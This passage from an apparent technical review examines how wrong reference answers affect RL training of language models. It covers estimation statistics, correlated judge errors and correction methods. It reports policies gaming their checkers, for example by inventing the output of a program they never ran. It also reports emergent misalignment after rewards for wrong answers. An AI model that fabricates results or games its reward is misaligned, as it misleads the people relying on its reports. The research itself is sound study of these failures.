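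With false positives, the result depended on what else the policy did when it used the rewarded word. Responses with "Certainly" opened with the word and then did the sum properly. To use "python", the policy wrote a short program it could not run and made up the output. Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the conditional advantage, the average advantage that responses containing a pattern would have received from an accurate checker. Patterns that were common before training led to collapse if their conditional advantage was negative, and usually to a plateau if it was positive. Rare patterns with a negative conditional advantage disappeared.

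The error rate at the start of training predicted the outcome poorly. One checker accepted answers within a certain distance of the truth in either direction. Keeping only the half of this range above the truth, or only the half below it, reduced the checker's errors at first but made the final policies less accurate, especially OLMo. The one-sided error probably taught them to overestimate or underestimate.

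A repeated annotation mistake differs from these planted errors in two ways. Correct answers still earned full reward under the planted false positives, so a policy could keep both the habit and the right answer. If an annotator treats compound growth as linear, the reference rejects the correct answer as well as accepting the wrong one, which puts more pressure on the policy to change. But an annotator's mistake affects only some questions, whereas the planted errors applied to all of them, and training on the remaining references discourages the mistake.

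The one-sided error is probably the closest match to an annotator's bias, because it rewards a particular mistake. The BIRD queries that omit DISTINCT also fit this pattern. Omitting it is common and often harmless, so its conditional advantage is probably not strongly negative. Training therefore seems more likely to plateau, with the model still omitting DISTINCT, than to collapse.

Such habits can also persist after later correction. When Egashira and colleagues used an accurate checker on every tenth step, it largely eliminated the plateaus but only slowed the collapse. Using it on every second step prevented the collapse. In most cases, the policy kept the rewarded pattern and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

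### When the policy writes its own references

The model copies mistakes most completely when the reference is its own most common answer, because it already produces every wrong answer that training then rewards. In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base this way on 7,500 mathematics problems. The training reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996, apparently out of a maximum of 2 for matching the reference and formatting the answer correctly, while accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%.

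By the end, the policy answered nearly every question with 1. About 2.4% of the problems have 1 as their answer, so its remaining accuracy was coincidental. Zhu and Kang also saw signs of collapse on AIME after 400 steps of training with stored wrong references, while the model trained on clean data kept improving.

Ye and colleagues attribute the collapse to the parameters that all questions share. An update that makes 1 more likely on one question makes it slightly more likely on the rest, where it then wins more votes. Changing a few answer tokens also adds little to the penalty for drifting from the starting model, because that penalty is summed over every token in the response. The final answers drifted much faster than the reasoning, and the collapse did not occur when the team blocked updates to the answer tokens. In one response from the ordinary runs, the policy correctly derived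 that two numbers add up to −5/3 and then gave a different final answer.

A larger model delayed the problem but did not avoid it. Qwen3-14B-Base improved from 76.3% to 79.8% and then fell to 75.1%.

*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) also identifies wrong references as the main cause of this kind of collapse, and finds that some do far more damage than others. When the number of corrections was limited, fixing the references that produced advantages furthest from those the true answer would give helped most. Correcting the same number at random did not stop the collapse.

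Stored references are less dangerous in this respect because they do not change with the policy and their errors usually vary. A faulty pipeline that often stored the same default answer, such as 0 or option A, would come closer to the collapse that Ye and colleagues describe.

### Carrying a mistake over to new questions

Copying a wrong answer to one training question matters little unless the policy makes the same mistake on other questions. To test whether it does, researchers could train two policies on the same questions, one with correct references and one with references that all treat compound growth as linear, then count how often each policy makes that mistake on new problems. No published experiment appears to have done this with reinforcement learning and wrong references, but several results are relevant.

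Egashira and colleagues come closest, because they generated new arithmetic problems for every step and used each problem once, so the policy could not earn its rewards by memorising answers. The habits it learned, such as inventing the output of a program, must have carried over to problems it had not seen. This is good evidence that a mistake can spread within one type of problem if it is rewarded on every problem of that type.

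Zhu, Jin and colleagues traced test failures to a missing DISTINCT, which suggests that models also copy mistakes from real annotations. But the team worked backwards from the failures, and models leave out the keyword for other reasons too, so these omissions may not have been copied.

Some odd behaviour learned in training appears only on the question that produced it. After about 1,400 steps on the wind-pressure problem, Wang and colleagues' policy answered it with a correct calculation surrounded by meaningless text in several languages. Its responses to test problems remained readable, and it scored 74% on MATH-500. Training used only one question, so the policy may have learned to treat it as a special case.

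*Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to imitate a student with a particular misconception, and the model's accuracy fell even on types of problem to which the misconception did not apply. Adding correct examples prevented this loss, but the model could still reproduce the misconception where it was relevant. Reinforcement learning on a dataset with mostly correct references might similarly confine a mistake to the problems it fits without removing it. But fine-tuning shows the model every step of the faulty reasoning, whereas a wrong reference can only reward reasoning that the policy already produces.

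Rewarding wrong answers in one subject can also change a model's behaviour outside that subject. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used reinforcement learning with graders that rewarded incorrect responses in a narrow area. As training went on, the models became more misaligned in general, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The effect was stronger in models without safety training.

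Those graders rewarded incorrect responses throughout, so the models could learn to be wrong on purpose. In a dataset with 5% wrong references, a policy that did this would lose far more rewards than it gained. The result still shows that rewarding wrong answers, with no written examples to imitate, can change how a model behaves on unrelated questions.

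## How to estimate the share of wrong references

The harm from wrong references depends partly on how many there are, and developers rarely know how many their own data contains. They can pay people to check a sample, which is slow and expensive. They can also have models search the whole dataset for suspicious answers, but models have trouble telling a wrong reference from a hard question.

### Checking a random sample

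The most direct method is to draw questions at random, have specialists solve them and count the wrong references. If a share w of all references is wrong, a sample of 100 contains no wrong references with probability (1 − w)^100. This probability is 5% when w is about 3%, so finding no wrong references in a sample of 100 rules out a share above about 3% with 95% confidence. For other sample sizes with no wrong references, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of questions.

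| Errors found | Share of sample | 95% range for the whole dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 100 | 0% | 0–3% |
| 5 of 100 | 5% | 2.2–11.2% |
| 50 of 1,000 | 5% | 3.8–6.5% |
| 8 of 20 | 40% | 22–61% |
| 372 of 600 | 62% | 58–66% |

The size of the dataset hardly affects the precision of the estimate, since a sample of 1,000 questions works about as well for a set of 20,000 as for a set of two million. Estimating a low error rate precisely requires a large sample. To measure a rate of 5% to within one percentage point, specialists would have to check about 1,800 questions.

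The row with eight errors in 20 is Zhu and Kang's first sample of the supposedly wrong answers from *Spurious Rewards*. The range for that sample is 22% to 61%, but their full recheck removed 16.4%. If 16.4% were the true share, a sample of 20 would contain eight or more correct answers only about 1% of the time.

Bad luck is therefore possible but unlikely. It becomes more plausible if researchers tend to start a full recheck only when a small first sample looks alarming. The recheck may also have missed some correct answers, because it removed an answer only if GPT-5 Pro had listed an equivalent one as valid. A person reading the problem could accept an answer missing from that list. Zhu and Kang describe 16% as a minimum.

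The manual review of 100 GPT-5 decisions found no mistakes, which limits that model's error rate to 3%. This limit applies to the comparisons and may not cover valid answers that GPT-5 Pro failed to list. A true share of wrong references slightly above 20% would be consistent with both the small sample and an incomplete recheck.

These ranges account only for sampling error and assume that the checkers are right. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, divide labelling errors into those caused by the item, by lasting traits of the annotator and by passing circumstances such as fatigue. Asking the same person twice can expose slips caused by fatigue, and asking a second person may fill gaps in the first one's knowledge. Neither check helps much if the wording misleads everyone. The two full relabelings of ImageNet mentioned earlier put the error rate at 11.1%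 and 15.7%. They covered the same images, so sampling explains none of the difference.

### Correcting for a solver's own mistakes

A strong model can attempt every question in a dataset. The share of questions on which it disagrees with the reference, D, is easy to measure, but some of the disagreements are the model's own mistakes. Let a be its accuracy on questions with a right reference and m the chance that it matches a wrong one. Then:

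D = (1 − w)(1 − a) + w(1 − m)

The model's mistakes on sound questions contribute (1 − w)(1 − a), and the wrong references that it fails to match contribute w(1 − m). Solving for the share of wrong references gives:

w = (D − (1 − a)) ÷ (a − m)

Suppose the model disagrees with 25% of the references. If it correctly answers 85% of the questions with correct references and matches 5% of the wrong references, then the share of wrong references, w, is (0.25 − 0.15) ÷ (0.95 − 0.15), or 12.5%. If its accuracy on the questions with correct references is 80%, the estimate drops to 6.7%. At 75%, the estimate is zero because the model's own mistakes explain all of the disagreement.

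| Accuracy on sound questions (a) | Wrong share if m is 5% | Wrong share if m is 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 17.6% | 30.0% |
| 85% | 12.5% | 22.2% |
| 80% | 6.7% | 12.5% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% |

The table assumes 25% disagreement throughout. An m of 40% is realistic for some kinds of error, since the models that Jiang and colleagues tested gave 22% to 43% of TriviaQA's outdated answers. When a solver makes the same mistake as the reference, their answers agree and the error goes undetected, so assuming too low an m underestimates the share of wrong references.

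Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models that grade responses. The denominator, a − m, is Youden's index for the solver as a detector of wrong references. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when this index is small.

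A developer has to estimate *a* from human-checked questions in the same dataset, not take it from a published benchmark, because it depends on how hard the questions are. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the resulting uncertainty. Suppose specialists check 200 random questions and find 175 right references and 25 wrong ones. If *a* is 85% and *m* is 5%, the corrected estimate is 12.5%, give or take 5.9 points, even if the solver has attempted millions of other questions. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from *a*.

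Counting the 25 wrong references directly also gives 12.5%, but with a margin of only 4.6 points, so using the solver made the estimate less precise. Lee and colleagues identify conditions under which the correction works better than human checking alone, but this example does not meet them.

The solver can still help if it is used to adjust the human count instead of replacing it. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes a method called PPI++ that does this. If the solver disagrees with the references more often in the checked sample than in the whole dataset, the sample probably has a larger share of wrong references than the dataset does, so PPI++ lowers the estimate. In the example, using PPI++ would reduce the margin of error to about 3.6 points.

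Developers can also show a model the stored answer and ask whether it is wrong, but such a judge may miss most errors. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that judges of AI agents handling customer transactions detected only about a fifth of known kinds of defect. With a judge that weak, a reported defect rate of 10% would correspond to a true rate of very roughly 29% to 56%, and a report of no defects would be almost no evidence that the answers are correct.

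### Hard questions look like wrong references

If a solver repeatedly fails a question, the question may be too hard for it or the reference may be wrong. Guo compared the strictest photograph filter described earlier, which kept only images that all 66 classifiers got wrong, with a wrong-label detector. The detector ranked images by the classifiers' average confidence in the stored label and selected the lowest-ranked ones, as many as the filter kept. Wrong labels made up 61% of the filter's selection and 58% of the detector's, and the two selections shared 77% of their images.

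Suppose 5% of the references in a training set are wrong, and a solver never matches 90% of those and never solves 10% of the questions with correct references. It will fail on 14% of the dataset, but only about a third of those questions will have wrong references. Dropping every question it fails would remove about two hard questions with correct references for each one with a wrong reference.

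A stronger solver leaves fewer sound questions unsolved. For its reasoning model *Magistral* (2025), Mistral filtered a collection of about 700,000 problems and trained a 24-billion-parameter model on those that remained. That model then graded the whole collection again, attempting each problem 16 times. The developers believe that the weaker model used for the first pass would have discarded many difficult problems as unsolvable.

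They also removed problems on which most attempts gave the same answer and that answer differed from the reference. Such agreement is usually better evidence of a wrong reference than failure alone, because a model that cannot solve a problem tends to give different answers across attempts. But a model can also make the same mistake every time.

### How developers filter their data

*Aryabhata 2*, a paper about a model for Indian entrance exams, checked the answer keys of about 1.36 million questions in stages. GPT-OSS-120B solved each question once, and a second model judged whether its answer matched the key. If it did not, GPT-OSS-120B made four new attempts, and then 16 more if none of those matched. The key was accepted if any attempt matched it.

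| Stage | Attempts per question | Share of all questions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 80% |
| 2 | 4 | 8% |
| 3 | 16 | 4% |
| Never confirmed | 21 in total | 8% |

The 8% could be above or below the true share of wrong keys, because it probably includes some hard questions with correct keys and leaves out wrong keys that an attempt happened to match. If each attempt has a 5% chance of matching a particular wrong key, at least one of 21 independent attempts will match it 66% of the time. Even with a 1% chance per attempt, 19% of such keys will be matched. Repeated sampling therefore keeps more hard questions but also more active wrong references.

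The wrong keys that remain may be concentrated in the hardest part of the training data. The developers sorted the accepted questions by how often a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, answered them correctly in four attempts. They saved the questions with no correct attempt for the last phase of training, which used up to 128 rollouts per question. A question whose wrong key matched only one of 21 attempts is likely to be among them, and a large number of rollouts gives the model many chances to match that key again.

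In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) built GURU, a training set covering six areas. To filter its questions, they ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a stronger Qwen3 model 16 times on each one. They dropped a question if the strong model never solved it, if the weak model solved it at least 15 times, or if the weak model matched the reference more often than the strong one.

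That last rule is meant to detect signs of active wrong references. Cheng and colleagues found that the weak model often beat the strong one because the reference answer was wrong, and they suspect that the weak model had memorised that answer during earlier training.

The rule also removes many sound questions by chance. If both models solve a question half the time, the weak one will score higher in 43% of such comparisons. The losses were heaviest in science, where the questions came from WebInstruct-verified and the team also required a large performance gap between the two models. Filtering by difficulty cut the science questions from 31,700 to 3,600. This reduction does not measure the error rate of WebInstruct-verified, because the filter also removed easy questions and those on which the models performed similarly.

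### Detecting errors from the scores of many models

Item response theory, a method from educational testing, uses the whole pattern of who answers a question correctly. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, applied it to seven benchmarks with 114 models as the test-takers. For each question, they fitted a curve to the chance P that a model matches the reference:

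P = c + (d − c) × σ(s(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's overall ability and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. The question's difficulty, b, sets where the curve rises, and s sets how steeply it rises. A very weak model matches the reference with probability c, often by guessing, and a very strong model matches it with probability d.

On a hard but sound question, only the best models succeed, but d is still close to 1. When the reference is wrong, better models are more likely to find the true answer and so less likely to match the reference. Land and Bikel first estimated each model's ability from questions on which better models did better. They then fitted a curve to each question's responses twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0, and flagged the question if the curve with d at 0 fit the responses better.

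This flagged 874 of 19,164 questions. Of these, 81% were mislabelled or had no single best answer, compared with 3% of the rest. Among the 200 most suspicious questions, 95% were mislabelled. The percentages imply roughly 710 faulty questions among those flagged and 550 among the others, so the method missed more than two-fifths of the faulty questions. It missed that many despite the 3% rate because there were about 20 times as many unflagged questions as flagged ones.

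GPT-5.4 decided which questions were faulty after reading arguments from models on both sides. Removing it from the panel of test-takers hardly changed the ranking, but the detector and its judge could still make the same mistakes as other models. A much simpler method, ranking questions by how often the ten best models missed the reference, did almost as well, with 91.5% of the top 200 mislabelled. Using a panel of only seven models reduced the share mislabelled among the 100 most suspicious questions from 98% to 71%.

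The method can wrongly flag a hard question as having a wrong reference if weak models guess at random and strong models all choose the same plausible wrong option. Land and Bikel think this happened on six flagged questions from GPQA-Diamond, whose reference answers they assumed to be correct. Some of the six may actually have wrong references, since the hand check described earlier found a wrong label in GPQA-Diamond.

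Truong and colleagues use a simpler test based on the same theory. If one general ability explains the scores, models that match the reference on a question should tend to score well overall. They flag a question when this correlation is weak or negative. Experts confirmed faults in up to 84% of the flagged questions across nine benchmarks, but none of the team's three statistical signals found every invalid question in GSM8K. A benchmark that mixes unrelated skills can also produce negative correlations even if none of its questions are faulty.

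### Detecting errors from a trained model

The label-swap audit needs only one model and the data used to train it. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) developed it mainly on image labels in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*. For each image, they calculate how the model's parameters would have to change to make the label more likely. They keep the relative sizes of these changes and average them for each class.

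A photograph of a cat labelled "dog" produces a pattern that resembles neither a typical dog's nor a typical cat's. Relabelling it as "cat" moves its pattern close to those of the other cats. For every image, the auditor tries the nearest alternative label and flags the image if it fits better under that label.

The label-swap audit works even after the model has memorised its wrong labels. In one test, 39.4% of the labels were wrong, and after two passes through the data the model's predictions disagreed with 39.5% of the labels. After 40 passes, they disagreed with only 0.6%, while the audit still flagged 28.9%. A solver trained on a set of references is therefore a poor choice for checking them.

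The share of references that a detector flags equals the true error rate times the detector's recall (the share of errors it finds), divided by its precision (the share of its flags that are right). The label-swap audit has high precision but misses many errors, so its estimate is a lower bound on the true error rate. In one set of tests on fully trained models, its estimate was between 54% and 96% of the true rate. On another image set, it found only 28% of mix-ups between closely related classes, compared with 54% of other errors.

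Confident learning, an older method, trains models on part of the data and flags labels in the held-out part that conflict with the models' predictions. In Li and colleagues' comparison, its estimates averaged 93% of the true error rate, compared with 74% for the label-swap audit, but fewer of its flags were correct. It also needed four extra training runs. Both methods require classes with many examples. An answer such as 12.7 to a mathematics problem belongs to no class, so neither method applies directly to most RLVR data.

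### When judges make the same mistakes

Developers can also combine answers from several models, as dataset builders have long done with human annotators. Dawid and Skene introduced a standard method for this in 1979. It can start from the majority answer to each question and estimate how often each annotator disagrees with it. It then recalculates the likely answers, giving reliable annotators more weight, and repeats these steps until the estimates barely change.

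Such methods usually assume that annotators make mistakes independently once the true answer is given. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, point out that this assumption fails when models share errors. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the chance that both accept the same false claim is:

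p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose each of two models accepts 10% of wrong references. If their errors are independent, only 1% of wrong references will be accepted by both, but if their errors have a correlation of 0.3, the share rises to 3.7%. In one of Gorbett and colleagues' comparisons, using models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but reduced the share of false claims that both models accepted only from 9.8% to 8.9%.

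Adding more judges brings little new information. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors were so correlated that their nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been wrong. Dawid and Skene's method and other weighting schemes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost. The human annotators also disagreed on many of the items, so some of these errors are debatable. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a similar loss, with ten judges equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones.

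When models share errors, their majority vote can make a correct reference look wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. An auditor who trusted the majority would have rejected many correct references. Using better models may not solve this problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes.

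Models can also apply different standards. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (Song, Watson and colleagues, 2026) audited labels that record which of two responses a person preferred, using models from Google, Meta and Anthropic to judge 450 suspicious cases. Any two of the models agreed on 60% to 68% of the cases, and all three agreed on 48%. They differed mainly in how much evidence they required before calling a label wrong. The number of confirmed errors therefore varied fivefold with the voting rule, from 191 when the Google model alone decided to 118 when at least two models had to confirm an error and 38 when all three did.

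A developer can avoid depending on these judgments by using a solver only to decide which questions people check. In the earlier example, the solver disagrees with 25% of the references. Specialists could check 100 random questions from the disagreements and 100 from the rest, then weight the two error rates by 25% and 75%. With the same error rates as before, they would find about 48 wrong references among the disagreements and one among the rest. The margin of error would be about 2.8 percentage points, compared with 4.6 for a simple random sample of 200.

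This calculation does not require estimating a or m, and errors that the solver shares with the references do not bias it. Checking the 100 agreements matters even though they will contain few errors, because only they can include wrong references that the solver matches. If the solver is the policy, those wrong references are the active ones.

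## Training methods that correct or discount doubtful references

Specialists can rarely check a whole training set, so some wrong references remain in it. Some training methods adjust every reward for the errors the checker probably makes, while others replace or drop individual references when the policy's rollouts cast doubt on them. The adjustments help with random errors but have failed against wrong references. Replacing references works better, provided the policy can find the right answer by itself.

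### Adjusting rewards for known error rates

Suppose a checker makes random errors and somebody has measured its false positive rate (FPR) and false negative rate (FNR). The backward correction replaces each reward with:

corrected reward = (observed reward − FPR) ÷ (1 − FPR − FNR)

The denominator, 1 − FNR − FPR, is Youden's index, J. A correct rollout earns an observed reward of 1 with probability 1 − FNR, so its corrected reward averages (1 − FNR − FPR) ÷ J, which is 1. An incorrect rollout earns an observed reward of 1 with probability FPR, so its corrected reward averages (FPR − FPR) ÷ J, which is 0. These averages equal the rewards an error-free checker would give, so the correction is unbiased.

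If the checker flips a quarter of its verdicts at random, J is 0.5. The correction turns an observed reward of 1 into 1.5 and a reward of 0 into −0.5. A correct rollout gets 1.5 three-quarters of the time and −0.5 otherwise, so its average reward is 1. But the two possible rewards are twice as far apart as before, so individual rewards are noisier. The smaller J is, the more rollouts it takes for the errors to average out.

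The correction subtracts one constant from each reward and divides by another, so it would not change the advantages in ordinary GRPO. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which removes any added constant, and divides by the group's standard deviation, which removes any change of scale. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore modify GRPO to divide by an estimate of the standard deviation that error-free rewards would have had. Dr. GRPO needs no such change because it omits the division.

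With Dr. GRPO and a single pair of error rates for the whole dataset, the correction multiplies every advantage by 1 ÷ J. This changes only how much the reward counts relative to the penalty for drifting from the starting model, not which rollouts the update favours. A developer could get the same balance without the correction by multiplying the penalty's weight by J.

### Estimating the rates

El Mansouri and colleagues used reward models, which judge a solution without a stored answer. To measure the models' error rates, they set aside 20% of GSM8K's training questions, about 1,494. They left half of the solutions correct and changed numbers in the other half to make them wrong, then counted each model's mistakes. One model accepted 21.6% of the wrong solutions and rejected 32.4% of the correct ones. Another, AceMath-7B-RM, accepted only 2.0% of the wrong solutions but rejected 39.2% of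 the correct ones. These rates may not hold in training, since the mistakes a policy makes can differ from altered numbers.

The correction raised accuracy on GSM8K by 2.3 to 6.7 points across two small policies and two reward models. On programming problems, it added 1.5 points for one policy and 0.1 for the other.

The full correction raised Qwen3-0.6B's score by 2.65 points, from 76.47% to 79.12%, but another comparison by El Mansouri and colleagues suggests that chance could account for gains of this size. They also trained the model with corrected rewards and GRPO's usual division, which mathematically should give the same result as no correction. It scored 72.82%, 3.65 points lower than without correction. This drop probably reflects variation between runs, though El Mansouri and colleagues take it as evidence that both parts of their method are necessary.

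Correction recovers only part of the accuracy lost to errors, even when the exact error rates are known. When El Mansouri and colleagues added random errors with a false positive rate of 30% and a false negative rate of 40%, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on the MATH benchmark fell from 52.2% to 24.9%. Correction using those rates raised it only to 31.6%.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) also study a forward correction, which needs only the FNR. It weights each rollout so that the average update points in the right direction, using a weight of FNR for a rewarded rollout and FNR − 1 for an unrewarded one. The average weight is then (1 − FNR) × FNR + FNR × (FNR − 1) = 0 for a correct rollout and −J for an incorrect one. The policy learns by moving away from incorrect rollouts, and the FPR affects only how fast it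 learns.

According to Gupta and Joshi, Cai and colleagues estimate the false negative rate during training by sending about 10% of the rule-based checker's rejections to a small language model. When the checker wrongly rejected certain answer formats, the policy scored 31.2 with the correction and 20.4 without it. With real checkers, the gain was 1.2 to 2.8 points. But if the small model compares answers with the stored reference, its estimate will miss correct answers that were rejected because the reference was wrong.

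*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proposes learning only from rejections when a checker's rejections are reliable but its acceptances are not. The public tests supplied with programming problems are one such checker. They caught 82% to 91% of incorrect programs, so a program that passes may still be wrong. The method doesn't suit wrong references, because they make rejections unreliable too. In the earlier example with 15 as the reference, five of the six rejected rollouts were correct.

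### Why the corrections fail on wrong references

Both corrections assume that the chance of an error depends only on whether the response is correct. Zhu and Kang tested the forward correction in a setting where this assumption is false. They replaced half of the references used to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the model's own wrong answers, then compared GRPO with five other algorithms.

| Algorithm | Difference from GRPO |
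|---|---|
| Forward correction | Adjusts for the noise rates, here the true ones |
| Dr. GRPO | Omits the division by the standard deviation |
| TIS | Corrects for mismatches between the software that writes rollouts and the software that trains on them, and skips groups with uniform rewards |
| DAPO | Skips groups with uniform rewards and lets token probabilities rise further than they fall in one update |
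| SAPO | Adapts the limit on each update |

All five methods ended 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO trained on clean references. None beat GRPO trained on the same wrong references by more than 2 points on every benchmark, and none solved more problems when given several attempts.

When training skips groups with uniform rewards, the wrong references it removes are mostly inactive ones, which did little harm. Changing the limit on an update affects its size but does not turn it towards the right answer.

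Reward correction fails most clearly in the eight-rollout example, where the correct answer is 12 and the reference is 15. If 20% of a dataset's questions are like this one, the pooled FPR and FNR are the 13% and 20% calculated earlier. With those rates, the backward correction gives each 15 a reward of 1.3 and each 12 a reward of −0.2, which still favours the wrong answer. The rates for this question alone, 67% and 100%, would give each 15 a reward of −0.5 and each 12 a reward of 1, which favours the correct answer. But anyone who knew those rates would also know that the reference was wrong and could replace it.

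The forward correction did no better on BIRD's original annotation errors. Models trained with it scored 5.1 to 16.3 points below models trained on repaired data, compared with 5.7 to 12.1 points for plain GRPO. The correction made the result significantly worse for GPT-OSS-120B.

A noise rate of 50% is a severe test, and the mathematics results come from one model. The methods might do better at 10%, but wrong references lower scores by only about 1.5 points at that rate, so an improvement would be hard to measure.

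### Replacing references during training

Online label refinement, which Yang and colleagues developed, replaces individual references. It relies on the early improvement that they found even on questions with wrong references. For each question, the method works as follows:

1. On every pass through the data, record the most common final answer among the rollouts and the share of rollouts that gave it.
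2. Train on the stored reference for the first few passes. Five worked best in most settings.
3. Then fit a straight line to the recorded shares. The share must be rising by more than a set amount per pass, and 5 percentage points usually worked best.
4. Check that the current most common answer has also been the most common one over the question's whole history.
5. If both conditions hold, use this answer as the reference. Otherwise, keep the stored one.

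Suppose the share of rollouts ending in 12 is 3/8, 4/8, 4/8, 5/8 and 6/8 over five passes. The fitted line rises by almost 9 percentage points per pass, and 12 has been the most common answer in every pass, so it replaces 15 as the reference.

The rule cannot correct a wrong reference if the policy was confident and right from the start. If seven or eight of the eight rollouts give the same answer on all five passes, the share has too little room to rise, so the method keeps the stored reference. When the eighth rollout matches the wrong reference, it still gets a large advantage.

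Yang and colleagues tested the method in their comparison of active and inactive wrong references, which used 800 mathematics problems. Each cell below gives accuracy with plain GRPO, then with refinement.

| Share of wrong references | Mathematics, inactive | Mathematics, active | Other subjects, inactive | Other subjects, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 → 44.9% | 38.2 → 44.0% | 60.9 → 62.1% | 56.8 → 60.4% |
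| 30% | 38.7 → 44.4% | 37.0 → 38.7% | 58.0 → 60.7% | 52.6 → 58.5% |
| 50% | 36.1 → 44.9% | 35.5 → 41.9% | 57.2 → 61.0% | 49.1 → 53.9% |
| 70% | 36.8 → 38.9% | 35.0 → 37.2% | 54.7 → 58.2% | 46.7 → 54.8% |
| 90% | 36.2 → 37.4% | 21.7 → 25.1% | 51.8 → 57.2% | 25.8 → 26.5% |

Refinement helped in every comparison. In mathematics, the average gain was 3.6 points with inactive wrong references and 3.9 with active ones. The size of any single gain is uncertain. For example, with active wrong references, the refined policy did 3.2 points better in mathematics at 50% noise than at 30%, and the added noise is unlikely to have caused that improvement.

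When half the references were wrong and active, the method's replacement answers were right more than 90% of the time. Using only one of the two conditions lowered this accuracy by about 20 percentage points. The method reduced the proportion of active wrong references by about 30%, leaving many in place.

Some simpler methods did better than refinement outside mathematics. With 50% active wrong references, refinement scored 53.9% on the other subjects, while training on the majority vote instead of the stored answers scored 57.7% and penalizing overconfidence scored 56.2%. In mathematics, refinement was clearly ahead at 41.9%, compared with 36.9% for the majority vote and 36.6% for the overconfidence penalty.

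A larger test used 4,000 questions, half of them with wrong references. In mathematics, the gains were 3.6 points for active references and 5.6 points for inactive ones. In other subjects, the gains were 0.4 and 3.6 points, respectively.

Even 4,000 questions is a small dataset for this kind of training. The method needs several passes over the data before it can replace any reference answers, so it can't help in a run that uses each question only once or twice. A developer with a very large dataset would have to generate extra rollouts to build a history.

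No independent team appears to have replicated these results. *DE-Venus* reports the same largest gains to the decimal, such as 8.8 points for inactive references at 50% noise, but it shares many authors with the original paper and probably presents the same runs. It also describes a revised rule, under which the candidate must pass fixed reliability thresholds and have a better record than the stored answer by a set margin. This rule could catch answers that were common from the start, which the original rule misses, but the *DE-Venus* experiments do not compare the two.

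### When the majority is confidently wrong

Online label refinement checks whether an answer is popular, stable and becoming more common, but a wrong answer can be all three. For example, if a problem's reference answer is wrongly recorded as 15, and training on it has already made 15 the policy's usual answer, the method will not correct the reference.

The method can also replace a correct reference with a wrong one. Suppose the correct reference is 12, but the question is so hard that every rollout gets it wrong. The rewards are then all zero, so training on this question does not discourage the policy from consistently answering 9. If updates from other questions make 9 more common, the method makes 9 the new reference and starts to reward it.

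Yang and colleagues prove that the replacement is usually right when the correct answer is more likely than any wrong one. If a wrong answer is more likely, extra rollouts do not help.

Their results at 90% active noise show that the method can do little once the policy's answers are mostly wrong. Refinement brought mathematics accuracy to 25.1%, about the same as the untrained model's 24.8%, and left accuracy in the other subjects slightly below where it started. The fixed errors in a real dataset may be even harder to handle, since the wrong references in this experiment could change on every pass.

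Majority answers are often wrong on hard problems. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the most common answer was wrong on 26% of MATH-500 questions and 73% of AIME 2024 questions. They also describe an outside check that helped, which turned the majority answer into a formal statement and required a proof in Lean, a proof-checking language. Training with this check scored an average of 35.40 across nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 for training on true answers. The check only works for questions that software can translate into formal mathematics.

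### Buying a few expert answers

Another option is to pay specialists to answer the questions on which a wrong reference does the most damage. *When Self-Belief Misleads* measures that damage as the Euclidean distance between the advantages computed from the current reference and their true values.

In the eight-rollout example, reference 15 scores 5.3 and reference 9, which one rollout matches, scores 4.9. A wrong reference that no rollout matches scores 2.8, and a correct reference scores zero. The score therefore ranks active wrong references first, but computing it requires the true answer that the developer wants to buy.

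The paper's practical method, CARE, estimates the score with two small classifiers that use the policy's internal activations, the lengths of its responses and the distribution of its answers. The first classifier predicts whether the majority answer is right. For the doubtful questions, the second predicts how many of the other rollouts are right, which is enough to calculate the score. CARE obtains true answers for the questions with the highest predicted scores, trains on the majority answer where it seems reliable, and drops the rest.

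The experiments used Qwen3 base models and about 17,000 mathematics problems. In the three middle rows below, the developers obtained correct answers for 20% of the questions. The figures are average accuracy on six tests.

| References used in training | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority answers only | 23.18% | 32.03% | 36.52% |
| True answers for a random 20%, majority answers for the rest | 22.86% | 32.15% | 35.46% |
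| True answers where the actual score is highest, majority answers for the rest | 22.76% | 34.95% | 39.51% |
| CARE | 25.67% | 37.07% | 43.59% |
| True answers for all questions | 26.69% | 41.14% | 44.59% |

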